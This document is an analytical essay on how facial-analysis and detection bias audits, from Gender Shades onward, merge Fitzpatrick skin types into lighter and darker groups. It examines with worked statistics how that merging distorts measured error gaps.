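The sampling also made skin type hard to separate from region. About 570 of the 589 darker people sat in African parliaments, and about 590 of the 681 lighter people sat in Nordic ones. Comparing darker with lighter people in this benchmark is therefore almost the same as comparing Africans with northern Europeans, who also differ in facial features and hairstyles and had different photographers.

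Merging the types also makes the groups larger, an advantage that Buolamwini and Gebru do not mention but that is probably part of why the split became popular. Six types crossed with two genders make twelve groups, some of them tiny. Under the earlier labels, type IV included only 26 women, so a single error changes their error rate by almost four percentage points. Among all 271 darker women, one error changes the rate by less than half a point. If the true error rate were one in three, the margin of sampling error would be about 18 points either way for the 26 women and under six for the 271. This explanation is an inference from the group sizes, but anyone who wanted to report skin type and gender together would have run into the problem of small groups.

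Off-by-one labelling errors are a weaker reason to merge skin types than they seem. If some type VI women are randomly labelled V and some type V women are labelled VI, a real difference between the two types' error rates will look smaller. Such mislabelling seldom creates a large difference where none exists. An auditor can therefore report results by type with a warning about label error, and a large difference between neighbouring types would still be evidence of a real one.

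Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that the scale is skewed towards lighter skin, with three categories that can apply to people perceived as white, and is "fairly coarse" for everyone else. They use it as a starting point because of its scientific origins and its use in dermatology, but merging its categories into two groups makes it even coarser for people with darker skin.

### What lay inside the "darker" group

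The published article gives error rates for the merged skin type groups but not for any single type. It refers readers to a table in its supplementary material for results by gender and each of the six types.

MIT News reported that two of the systems had error rates of 46.5% and 46.8% for women of type VI, the most striking figures from the full breakdown. Those rates are barely better than chance, which would be 50%. The two systems were almost certainly Face++ and IBM, because Microsoft made too few errors on darker women to have a type VI rate that high unless it made almost none on types IV and V. Face++ and IBM had error rates of 34.5% and 34.7% for all darker women, so their average rate for types IV and V must have been below 34.5%. Merging the three types therefore lowered the reported error rate for the women with the darkest skin by about 12 points, which is as much as the entire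 gap between darker and lighter people for Microsoft or Face++.

In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, her written testimony for a US House committee hearing, Buolamwini (2019) reproduces the table of women's error rates by skin type and cites the maximum of 47%. She describes the women concerned as having "skin types associated with blackness", which moves from skin type back to race, the category the study had set out to avoid.

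Others have since reconstructed the counts behind the percentages, which is possible because each percentage must correspond to a whole number of people. The statistics book plots them in *22.1 How well do the softwares do?*, where error rates generally rise as skin gets darker, and are low for men and high for women. The counts are available in GmooG's *aFacial* (2024), a dataset for the statistical language R with one row for each combination of sex, skin type, system and outcome. Anyone can now calculate an error rate for each skin type, or divide the types into lighter and darker groups at a different point.

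The 2018 *Gender Shades* paper grew out of Buolamwini's master's thesis of the same name (Buolamwini, 2017), which used the same portraits but different skin type labels. A research assistant with no training in dermatology assigned the labels in the thesis. Buolamwini considered this acceptable because most of the parliamentarians were at one end of the scale or the other. These labels put 596 people in the darker group, compared with 589 in the paper. The thesis also tested a fourth classifier, a free research program trained on the Adience pictures.

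| System | South Africa (349 people) | Senegal (149) | Rwanda (75) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 18.2% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Face++ | 16.3% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Microsoft | 10.4% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Adience classifier | 35.5% | 28.9% | 25.3% |

In the thesis, IBM's error rate for the whole darker group was 22.8%, which does not represent any of the three countries well. The rate was almost 15 points higher in Rwanda than in South Africa. Most of the difference came from men, whom IBM misclassified 5.9% of the time in South Africa, 24.4% in Senegal and 21.4% in Rwanda. Its error rates for darker women were high in all three countries, at 33.1%, 38.7% and 40.0% respectively.

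According to Buolamwini and Gebru, the Senegalese parliamentarians had the darkest skin on average, so IBM's results fit the idea that its errors increased with darkness within types IV to VI. Microsoft's results don't, since its error rate was lowest of the three in Senegal. The Rwandan figures are also uncertain because the group is small. Microsoft's 17.1% error rate there matches 12 errors among 70 people, so five of the 75 are missing, presumably because the software found no face in their portraits. Leaving such portraits out makes a system look more accurate than it is for the people it fails on.

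### Photographs, hair and faces as rival explanations

Differences in photography could explain part of these results. Buolamwini and Gebru report that the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. Lighting and pose varied most in the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal. A system that is less accurate on badly lit or tilted faces would do worse on those two parliaments even if skin type itself did not affect its accuracy.

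To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately. Its portraits had about the same resolution as the European ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of any country's. Its parliament also had the widest range of skin types.

| System | Darker women (154) | Darker men (192) | Lighter women (27) | Lighter men (64) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
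| Face++ | 36.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 33.1% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The check is convincing for women. All three systems classified every lighter South African woman correctly and misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker women. There were only 27 lighter women, so their true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%, but the gap would still be large. Buolamwini and Gebru conclude that differences between the countries' photographs do not fully account for the results.

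For men, the check instead indicates that much of the skin gap came from Senegal and Rwanda, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Microsoft misclassified 6.0% of darker men in the full benchmark but none in the South African subset. IBM's gap between darker and lighter men was 11.7 points in the full benchmark and 4.1 in the South African subset. The photographs from Senegal and Rwanda may have been worse, or the men may have had darker skin. The benchmark has no lighter members of either parliament to compare them with.

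Two further pieces of evidence suggest that the photographs don't explain everything. The Adience classifier did better on darker people in Senegal and Rwanda than in South Africa, which would be surprising if the portraits from those two countries were simply harder to classify. Also, if a woman's chance of being misclassified depended only on her country's photographs, no group of African women should have a higher error rate than the women of the worst country. The highest country rate was 40.0% for IBM, in Rwanda, and 39.3% for Face++, in Senegal, but both systems misclassified more than 46% of type VI women. The benchmark had fewer than 120 of these women, so chance could account for part of the excess, but the result suggests that skin type, or something associated with it, mattered in addition to country.

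Buolamwini and Gebru say that darker skin may not be fully responsible for the errors, because it may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. At IBM Research, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), using a near-copy of the benchmark with 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. They changed the brightness of the skin in each picture, left the rest of the face unchanged, and ran the new pictures through IBM's classifier as it was in August 2018.

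Lightening or darkening the skin had little effect on most people's results. The simpler of two methods shifts the brightness of all the skin pixels by the same amount. With this method, 86.6% of the darker women's scores changed by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lightening the skin corrected the classifier's errors on five of the 212 darker women with this method, and on nine with a more realistic one. Darkening the skin produced new errors on at most two of 296 lighter women. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

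That conclusion is somewhat too strong. The classifier misclassified 17.5% of darker women, or about 37 people, so the nine corrected answers are about a quarter of those mistakes. The more realistic method also produced a small but statistically significant shift in darker women's average score. And lightening a finished photograph cannot restore detail that the camera lost by underexposing a dark face. Buolamwini and Gebru thought such underexposure was one way that skin colour might cause errors.

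The researchers then looked at hair length. IBM's classifier was right for 75% of darker women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% for lighter women. Short hair was also more common among the darker women (72%, against 46% of the lighter women). Hair length therefore explains some of the gap, but a gap remains among women with hair of the same length. When the team trained other classifiers and tested them on faces with the hair cropped out, the classifiers were still least accurate for darker women, at 66% against about 80% for lighter women in one version.

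Muthukumar and colleagues suspect that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks contribute to the gap, along with make-up, which their own classifier treated as strong evidence that a face was female. This is the most speculative part of their work, because they could not look inside IBM's product and examined a less accurate substitute. They were also studying their employer's system. Still, the experiments show that the two groups in Gender Shades differ in many ways, so nobody can attribute the whole gap between them to skin tone. The same applies to results by type, since type VI women may also differ from type IV women in hair and facial features.

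### What happened to the products and the data

IBM and Microsoft both retrained their systems within months. Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks* recorded IBM's statement to reporters that it had tested a new version on a similar set of images, and that the error rate for darker women had fallen to about 3.5%. Muthukumar and colleagues, who were IBM researchers, found a rate five times as high, 17.5%, in the version available that August. The two image sets may have differed, but both imitated the same benchmark.

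Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data and cut error rates by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for women, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. Buolamwini testified that a follow-up audit had found improvement at the companies, although their systems still did worst on darker women.

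The products have since been withdrawn or cut back. *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, an anniversary page from the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, reports that IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software and that Microsoft decided to retire gender classification from its face service in 2023. The 2017 classifiers are gone, so no one can rerun them on better-labelled pictures.

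The League has also stopped distributing the portraits, because European data protection law now covers many of them. In their place it announced a dataset, GS5-API-Results, containing the original answers that the companies' systems returned for the 2018 paper. In July 2026 the League was still inviting readers to sign up for notice of the dataset's release. It describes the contents only as the original results and doesn't mention skin type labels. Without a label for each person, researchers could not analyze the answers by skin type.

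The reconstructed counts give error rates for each skin type and gender, but they don't include each person's country, so they can't be used to compare, say, type VI women in South Africa with type V women photographed in the same parliament. That comparison would do much to separate the effect of skin type from the effect of the photographs, but it requires the classifier's answer, skin type and country for each parliamentarian.

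## Later audits that used the same split on other systems

After Gender Shades, auditors applied the split between types III and IV to street scenes, videos of paid actors and computer-generated portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked parliaments from opposite ends of the scale, so few of their subjects were near the split. The first follow-up audit reused their portraits, but nobody had picked the people in the later collections from opposite ends of the scale.

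### The 2018 retest of commercial classifiers

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, Face++ and IBM in August 2018. They added Amazon, whose face recognition product police were using, and Kairos, which had publicly discussed the first audit. They reused the 1,270 portraits and the dermatologist's labels, with 681 people in the lighter group and 589 in the darker. Keeping the two groups allowed a direct comparison with the 2017 results. Every person had a skin type, so there were no uncertain labels to handle, but the audit again left out faces that a system failed to find.

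| System | Error rate for darker women, 2017 | Error rate for darker women, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The 2018 rates for the first three follow from the reductions that Buolamwini and Raji report. IBM had released a new version 66 days after receiving the original results, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. IBM's 17.0% is close to the 17.5% that Muthukumar and colleagues measured the same month.

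This retest is the best argument for the two-group split. Anyone with the portraits and labels could repeat the measurement on a new version of a product, and the result was a single number that a company could try to lower. Microsoft used the audit's skin groups when it announced up to 20 times fewer errors on darker-skinned people. The retest found that the error rate for darker women had fallen by a factor of about 14. Companies would probably have found more to dispute in a table of twelve error rates, some based on a few dozen people.

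A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that the retest shows companies could reduce the bias but does not prove that the first audit caused the improvements. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos fit the idea that publicly naming companies led them to improve. But nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

A result for a single skin type can also be as easy to understand as one for a merged group. In the first audit, for example, the error rate for women of type VI was nearly 47%.

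A lower error rate for the darker group as a whole guarantees improvement for a skin type within it only if that type's rate would have fallen even if it accounted for all the remaining errors. The benchmark has 271 darker women, fewer than 120 of them type VI, and IBM's 17.0% corresponds to about 46 errors. If all 46 were on type VI women, their error rate would be at least 38%, compared with 46% or 47% in 2017. IBM's rate for darker women could therefore have halved with only a modest improvement for the women with the darkest skin.

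Microsoft made about four errors and Face++ about 11, too few for that to have happened. The error rate for type IV is still uncertain, because the earlier labels put only 26 women in that group. If all 11 of Face++'s errors were among those women, its error rate for them would be 42%. This is unlikely, but the merged figures cannot rule it out.

### Pedestrian detection

Self-driving cars use software to find people in camera images. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested whether such software detects darker-skinned pedestrians as well as lighter-skinned ones. They used BDD100K, a public collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area.

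The team credits Gender Shades for the idea of using the Fitzpatrick scale but does not repeat its argument about off-by-one errors. The team says it grouped the types this way because types 1 to 3 generally have lighter skin than types 4 to 6. Annotators never assigned individual types because their only options were "1–3", "4–6", skin they could not judge, and not a person.

In a trial, even the same annotator sometimes labelled the same small picture differently. The researchers therefore kept only pedestrians who filled at least 10,000 pixels. Three crowd workers labelled each of the 4,979 such pedestrians in the training images. At least two workers agreed on a skin group for 3,513 of them, 2,724 lighter and 789 darker, and the researchers discarded the other 29%. They labelled the 487 pedestrians in the validation images themselves, 387 as lighter and 100 as darker, and based their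 main results on these.

Discarding uncertain cases left people near the boundary between "lighter" and "darker" in the data. When three workers each choose one of two groups, one group always gets a majority. A picture could drop out only if at least one worker thought the skin was impossible to judge or the picture did not show a person. Someone of type III whom two workers called darker stayed in the data as darker.

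A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Researchers measure the box's overlap with the correct one as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages for eight detectors trained on a general image collection.

| Overlap required | Lighter | Darker | Gap |
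| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 | 0.6 points |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 | 11.2 points |
| Average of thresholds from 50% to 95% | 59.2 | 54.6 | 4.6 points |

The detectors found darker-skinned people almost as reliably as lighter-skinned people, but their boxes fitted darker-skinned people less closely. At the 50% threshold, two of the eight detectors did slightly better on darker-skinned people. A loose box can give the wrong position for a person, but that is less serious than missing the person.

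Wilson and colleagues then looked for other explanations:

- **Size:** The 10,000-pixel minimum excluded the smallest figures, which are the hardest to detect. The team did not compare the sizes of the lighter and darker people who remained.
- **Occlusion:** Removing people who were partly hidden raised the scores of both groups and widened the gap at 75% overlap to 12.5 points.
- **Time of day:** A detector trained on the driving images scored 63.9 for lighter and 58.4 for darker people by day. At night the order reversed, to 41.7 and 53.2, but only 15 of the night-time pedestrians were darker.

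These checks make occlusion and darkness unlikely explanations for the gap, but the sample is too small to establish how large the gap is. By the team's own calculation, a sample of 100 people measures the darker group's score only to within 17 points. Confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000 pedestrians in the darker group and 12,000 in the lighter group. All eight detectors were tested on the same 100 darker people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than results from eight separate samples would be. The team reports that the gap also appeared in the larger training set.

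Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, used the 3,513 training labels to test eight detectors, including some different from the earlier ones. They had two annotators label gender and age independently and measured their agreement, but used the existing skin labels unchanged. The lighter and darker groups came with the data, so they did not have to choose or defend them. They left skin tone out of their tests on European street scenes because those scenes contained too few dark-skinned people.

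On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of lighter and 29.7% of darker pedestrians, so they did no worse on darker skin overall, but results varied by detector. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed a significantly higher share of lighter people. RetinaNet, for example, missed 8.3% of lighter people and 4.4% of darker people. Three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors missed a higher share of darker people, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The gap by age was far larger, with the detectors missing children 20 percentage points more often than adults.

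The two audits agree more than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues counted a person as found if the boxes overlapped by more than half, and Wilson and colleagues had also found almost no gap at that threshold. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which tested a detector on 1,000 images for each shade of the Monk scale, shows that the choice of measure also matters with finer groups. The detector had higher recall (the share of people found) for lighter skin, but a measure of its confidence showed no significant difference.

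### Face detection in degraded pictures

Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested how well face detectors from Amazon, Microsoft and Google work on poor-quality images. For the skin type analysis, they used 21,444 frames from Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of paid actors. They degraded each frame in 15 ways, including blur, noise and artificial snow, at five strengths each. They recorded an error when a system detected a different number of faces in the degraded frame than in the original, so a face missed in both was not an error.

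The error rate was 8.5% on the 9,674 images in the lighter group and 9.7% on the 11,770 images in the darker group, a gap of 1.2 points. The only reason Dooley and colleagues give for merging the types is that it is "customary".

Much of this small gap comes from lighting. About 36% of the darker group's images were dimly lit, compared with 21% of the lighter group's, and the error rate was 12.5% in dim light and 7.8% in bright light. That difference alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.7 percentage points. After adjusting for lighting, age and gender, the team's statistical model still estimates about 10% higher odds of an error for people in the darker group, compared with 16% from the raw rates. The model also treats 4.9 million tests as separate observations, although they come from at most 3,011 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

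Unlike the pedestrian labels, these labels originally distinguished all six types. In *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues had eight raters label each actor. An uncertain vote counted as half, and each actor was assigned the type with the most votes. Hazirbas and colleagues describe three groups (I–II, III–IV and V–VI) as the common way to merge the types, but they released all six so that users could decide for themselves. About a third of the actors were type III or IV, which the two-group split puts in separate groups.

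Their tests of five prize-winning deepfake detectors suggest that type IV does not belong with types V and VI. The tests measured log-loss, which penalises confident wrong answers, so lower is better. The contest winner's loss was 0.173 for type III, 0.148 for type IV and 0.265 for type VI. All five detectors did better on type IV than on types II and III, and four of the five did worst on type VI. For most of the detectors, a single "darker" score for types IV to VI would therefore average one of the best results with the worst.

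The even larger jump in the same paper's gender classification results is probably an artefact. One classifier, LightFace, has a precision between 61% and 62% for types II to IV and about 42% for types V and VI. Its overall precision is only 44%. An ordinary average would be higher, because about two thirds of the actors are types I to IV and none of those types scores below 55%. The calculation probably averages over three genders, including "Other", which the classifiers cannot return and which only 0.1% of the actors chose. If those few people all had type V or VI skin, the zero for "Other" would lower the score for those two types by a third. Leaving out that zero gives about 63% for each, level with types II to IV. The other two classifiers show the same pattern.

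### Image generators

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight, but the people in computer-generated portraits do not exist, so auditors sort the portraits by apparent skin tone instead. In 2023 the Bloomberg reporters Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass used the two-group split to audit Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data* explains that they averaged the colour of the skin pixels in each picture, assigned the average to one of six categories, and counted three categories as lighter and three as darker.

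For "fast-food worker", 70% of the pictures showed darker skin, although 70% of American fast-food workers are white. Darker skin also appeared in 68% of the pictures of social workers. More than 80% of the pictures of chief executives and lawyers showed lighter skin, which is close to the share of white people in those jobs. Nicoletti calls the result "a world of extremes" in Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans* (2023).

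The difference between fast-food workers and chief executives is about 50 points, probably too large for lighting alone to explain. The comparison with employment data is weaker because it works only if the split between lighter and darker skin separates white people from everyone else, but Del Bino and colleagues measured white people whose skin ranged from light to tan. Averaging pixels is also a problem because Alipour and colleagues found that this kind of measurement barely distinguished types I to IV in ordinary photographs.

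The results of later audits can depend heavily on how people with medium skin are grouped. In 2026, *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* sorted pictures that four AI image generators made of anaesthesia and intensive care staff into three skin tone groups. Of these pictures, 70.7% were light, 26.5% medium and 2.9% dark. With only two groups, the darker share could have been anywhere from 2.9% to 29.4%, depending on how the medium pictures were divided.

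Other recent audits keep more detail. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) reports results for all six types, computed from pixels, and finds consistent results on the Monk scale. Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma*, measured skin colour on a continuous scale in pictures of people with 93 stigmatised identities. The newest of three Stable Diffusion versions produced skin that was 13.5% darker and 23.8% less red than the earlier versions, and a lighter-or-darker label would not have recorded the change in redness.

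Merging skin types does not always make labels reliable. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* used a program to label the skin in journal figures. The program matched a dermatologist's exact type 45.7% of the time and came within one type 90.7% of the time. After the types were merged into three pairs, agreement beyond chance (kappa) was still only 0.22. Kappa was low partly because 81% of the figures used for the check showed light skin, and partly because the program tended to choose darker types than the dermatologist did.

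### Which results can be regrouped

The audits of classifiers and detectors differ in how many people had skin types near the boundary between the lighter and darker groups, and in whether anyone can still break the results down by the six Fitzpatrick types.

| Audit | Lighter | Darker | People near the cut | Six types recoverable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buolamwini and Raji | 681 people | 589 people | Few: about 17% were type III or IV | Only for the 2017 results |
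| Wilson and colleagues | 387 people | 100 people | Unknown | No |
| Li and colleagues | 2,724 people | 789 people | Unknown | No |
| Dooley and colleagues | 9,674 images | 11,770 images | Many: about a third of the actors were type III or IV | Yes, from the labels in Casual Conversations |

For the face detection benchmark, a researcher could match each frame to its actor's original Fitzpatrick type and calculate an error rate for each of the six types without relabelling anyone. The pedestrian audits would need new labels, and the pictures may not be clear enough for annotators to tell six types apart, since they struggled with smaller pictures even when choosing between only two skin groups.

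## What merging does to the numbers

Recovering the six types is worthwhile because merging them changes an audit's result. A merged group's error rate depends on the mix of skin types in the group as well as on the system, so two careful audits of the same system can report very different error gaps between lighter and darker people.

### A merged error rate is a weighted mean

Suppose a test set has n₄ people of type IV, n₅ of type V and n₆ of type VI, and a system's error rates on them are e₄, e₅ and e₆. The system makes n₄e₄ errors on type IV, n₅e₅ on type V and n₆e₆ on type VI. Dividing all the errors by all the people gives

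darker error rate = (n₄e₄ + n₅e₅ + n₆e₆) / (n₄ + n₅ + n₆)

The error rate of a merged group is the mean of the error rates for its skin types, weighted by each type's share of the group. If a system misclassifies 5% of people of type IV, 15% of type V and 25% of type VI, the merged rate can be anywhere from 5% to 25%, depending only on the mix of types.

This mix differs a great deal between real test sets. Buolamwini's 2017 thesis gives the number of people of each type in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, IJB-A and Adience. The error rates in the second column below are invented, for an imaginary classifier that does well on lighter skin and gets steadily worse from type IV onwards.

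| Type | Invented error rate | Parliaments | IJB-A | Adience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1% | 79 | 13 | 69 |
| II | 1% | 432 | 165 | 1,337 |
| III | 2% | 163 | 220 | 486 |
| IV | 5% | 54 | 63 | 177 |
| V | 15% | 232 | 10 | 96 |
| VI | 25% | 310 | 29 | 29 |

The three darker groups have little in common. Type VI makes up 52% of the darker group in the parliamentary benchmark, 28% in IJB-A and 10% in Adience, while type IV makes up 9%, 62% and 59%. Applying the invented error rates to the real counts gives these results:

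| | Parliaments | IJB-A | Adience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter (I–III) | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Darker (IV–VI) | 19.3% | 11.7% | 10.1% |
| Gap, usual cut between III and IV | 18.1 points | 10.1 points | 8.8 points |
| Gap, cut between IV and V | 19.2 points | 20.4 points | 15.7 points |
| Gap, cut between II and III | 14.6 points | 4.1 points | 4.1 points |
| Worst type minus best type | 24 points | 24 points | 24 points |

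The classifier is the same in every column, but the usual gap is twice as large on the parliamentarians as on Adience. An auditor who tested one product on the parliamentarians and an equally bad one on Adience could conclude that the second was much fairer.

Psychologists ran into this problem long before computer vision researchers did. They call turning a graded measurement into two groups dichotomisation. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) point out that even when every study cuts the scale at the same point, the resulting groups can differ considerably between populations. Audits that all define the darker group as types IV to VI can therefore still be measuring groups with different mixes of those types.

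Composition can also change within one test set. If somebody added 300 people of type IV to the parliamentary benchmark, the imaginary classifier's error rate for the darker group would fall from 19.3% to 14.5%. The benchmark's owner might add them in good faith, since type IV is its smallest category.

### Moving the cut

Moving type IV into the lighter group nearly doubles the gap on Adience and doubles it on IJB-A, but adds only about one point on the parliamentarians. It also makes IJB-A the test set with the largest gap, instead of the parliamentarians. The gaps change because the classifier's 5% error rate on type IV is much closer to its rates on lighter types than to its rates on types V and VI. Most people in the darker groups of IJB-A and Adience are type IV with the usual cut, so they lower those groups' average error rates.

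Moving Type IV from the darker group to the lighter group also makes the classifier look worse on both. On Adience, the lighter group's error rate rises from 1.3% to 1.6% and the darker group's from 10.1% to 17.3%, because Type IV has a higher error rate than the group it joins and a lower one than the group it leaves.

For this imaginary classifier, a cut between IV and V separates low error rates from high ones better than the usual cut does. For a system whose errors jumped at type III, it would be worse than the usual cut. An auditor might be tempted to try every cut and report the one with the largest gap. In medical statistics, Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) report in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* that picking the cut with the most significant result raises the rate of false positives from the nominal 5% to around 25% to 50%, and exaggerates the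 difference between the groups. In their data on 207 patients with a liver disease, the "optimal" age for dividing old from young was 45 in a simple analysis and 65 after adjusting for other factors.

Six types allow only five cuts, so the inflation would be smaller than for a continuous measure such as age, but it would still occur, as it does when an algorithm picks the groups from the data. This is a point in favour of the customary cut between III and IV, because an auditor who adopts it before seeing any results cannot choose the cut to suit the results.

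### Errors that peak in the middle

The first imaginary classifier got worse as skin got darker. Another might do worst on medium skin, for example because its developers copied the parliamentary benchmark and trained it on people from both ends of the scale. Suppose its error rates for types I to VI are 2%, 4%, 12%, 12%, 4% and 2%.

On IJB-A this classifier has an error rate of 8.36% for the lighter group and 8.37% for the darker group. An auditor would report no disparity, although the classifier is wrong six times as often on types III and IV as on types I and VI. Its error rate for the darker group is 2.0 points lower than for the lighter group on the parliamentarians, and 2.5 points higher on Adience. The same classifier therefore appears fair, biased against lighter people or biased against darker people, depending on the test set.

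Royston and colleagues make the general point that an analysis with only two groups cannot detect any departure from a straight line. The deepfake detectors that Hazirbas and colleagues tested did better on type IV than on types II and III, so error does not always rise steadily with type. It is unclear how often such patterns occur in computer vision, because most audits could not have found one.

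### How much of the variation survives

Variance gives a way to count the loss. Assign each person in the test set the error rate of their type, and measure how far these rates spread around the overall rate. The spread divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = between-group variance + within-group variance

The between-group part equals p × (1 − p) × gap², where p is the share of people in the darker group. The within-group part is the variance of the rates inside each group, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size. Merging keeps the between-group part. It wipes out the within-group part, because everyone in a group now has the same rate. For the first imaginary classifier, in squared percentage points:

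| | Parliaments | IJB-A | Adience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total variance | 101.3 | 32.9 | 15.5 |
| Between groups (kept) | 81.2 | 16.6 | 9.3 |
| Within groups (lost) | 20.1 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Share lost | 20% | 50% | 40% |

At least 97% of the lost variance on each test set comes from within the darker group, where the classifier's error rates range from 5% to 25%. For the classifier that does worst on medium skin, the lighter/darker split loses nearly all the variance on IJB-A.

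For comparison, Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much explanatory power is lost when a bell-shaped variable with a straight-line relationship to an outcome is split in two. Splitting it at the mean keeps 64% of the variance that the variable originally explained. An off-centre cut keeps less: 58% at half a standard deviation from the mean, 44% at one and 27% at one and a half. In Adience, 14% of people are in the darker group, which on a bell curve would put the cut a little more than one standard deviation from the mean.

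Fitzpatrick types do not follow a bell curve, and errors need not follow a straight line across them, so Cohen's percentages are only a rough guide. For the imaginary classifier, the share kept is 80% on the parliamentarians, 50% on IJB-A and 60% on Adience. Still, Cohen had short scales in mind as well as continuous ones, and his examples of needless splitting include questionnaire items with four to six possible answers.

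Losing variance makes real effects harder to detect. In one of Cohen's examples, a study of 80 people has a 78% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30. Splitting the variable at the mean lowers that chance to 57%, the same as in a study of 50 people without the split. Royston and colleagues similarly estimate that splitting a bell-shaped variable at its median is equivalent to discarding about a third of the data.

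Merging can also make an effect look stronger by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.30, and splitting the variable raised the measured correlation in 24% of them. An auditor who finds a clearer disparity with two groups than with six can't conclude from this that two groups suit the data better.

A two-group label also controls poorly for skin type when researchers test other explanations for errors. Suppose a researcher tests whether short hair causes misclassification by comparing short-haired with long-haired women in the darker group, to hold skin type constant. Skin type still varies within that group. If short hair is more common among women of type VI than among women of type IV, the researcher will attribute to hair length some errors that go with skin type. Statisticians call this residual confounding, and it could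 have affected the hair comparison by Muthukumar and colleagues at IBM, who used two skin groups. MacCallum and colleagues simulated two correlated variables, where the second had no effect once the first was accounted for. After they split both at the median, the second appeared to have a statistically significant effect.

Researchers still split variables despite these problems. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found splits in 110 of them. Only 22 of the 110 gave any reason, and one of the reasons was that earlier studies had done the same. Dooley and colleagues' remark that merging Fitzpatrick types is "customary" resembles that reason.

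### Label errors at the cut

Buolamwini and Gebru had a better reason for merging the types, which was to account for off-by-one labelling errors, but merging doesn't help with mistakes between types III and IV. Those two types make up only 17% of the parliamentary benchmark, but 30% of Adience and 57% of IJB-A.

A short derivation gives the effect of such mistakes on the gap. Let D and L be the true error rates for darker and lighter people. Suppose that a share a of the people labelled darker are really lighter, and a share b of the people labelled lighter are really darker. If these misplaced people are typical of the groups they really belong to, then

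observed darker rate = (1 − a) × D + a × L

observed lighter rate = (1 − b) × L + b × D

and subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this identity and uses it to train fair classifiers on data with unreliable group labels. When a and b are both zero, the observed gap equals the true one. When they add up to 1, the labels contain no information about the groups and the observed gap is zero.

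If the first of the two dermatologists in Groh and colleagues' study labelled everything correctly, then a would be 22% and b about 5% for the second dermatologist's labels. A true gap of 10 points would then be measured as 7.3 points.

The formula assumes that misplaced people are typical of their true group. Off-by-one errors break that assumption, because everyone they move across the cut is of type III or IV, the types nearest to it. Suppose labellers mistake a fifth of the people of type III for type IV, and a fifth of those of type IV for type III. With the first imaginary classifier, the gap falls from 18.1 to 17.4 points on the parliamentarians, from 8.8 to 7.1 on Adience and from 10.1 to 7.5 on IJB-A. The formula predicts a larger fall on IJB-A, to 6.4. The actual fall is smaller because the classifier does better on type IV than on the rest of the darker group, so losing some people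 of type IV raises the average error rate for those who remain. An auditor who knew a and b and used them to correct the observed gap of 7.5 points would get 11.8, which is higher than the true gap of 10.1.

The assumption also fails if the same thing causes errors by both the labeller and the classifier. A dim photograph can make a person of type III look like type IV and can also cause the classifier to fail. Such photographs add errors to the darker group, so the observed gap may be larger than the true one. When labels come from photographs, it isn't safe to assume that labelling mistakes can only hide a disparity.

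Psychologists have used a broader form of the off-by-one defence, arguing that a crude measurement can at least be trusted to separate high from low. MacCallum and colleagues tested this by simulating scores for 10,000 people with known true values. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between people. Splitting the scores at the median reduced a reliability of 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true value, and a reliability of 0.60 to between 0.31 and 0.40.

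This result can hold even though the dermatologists agreed on 52% of pictures when using six types and 88% when using two groups. Two people agree more often when the question is easier, but an auditor then learns less from their answer about the skin in the picture.

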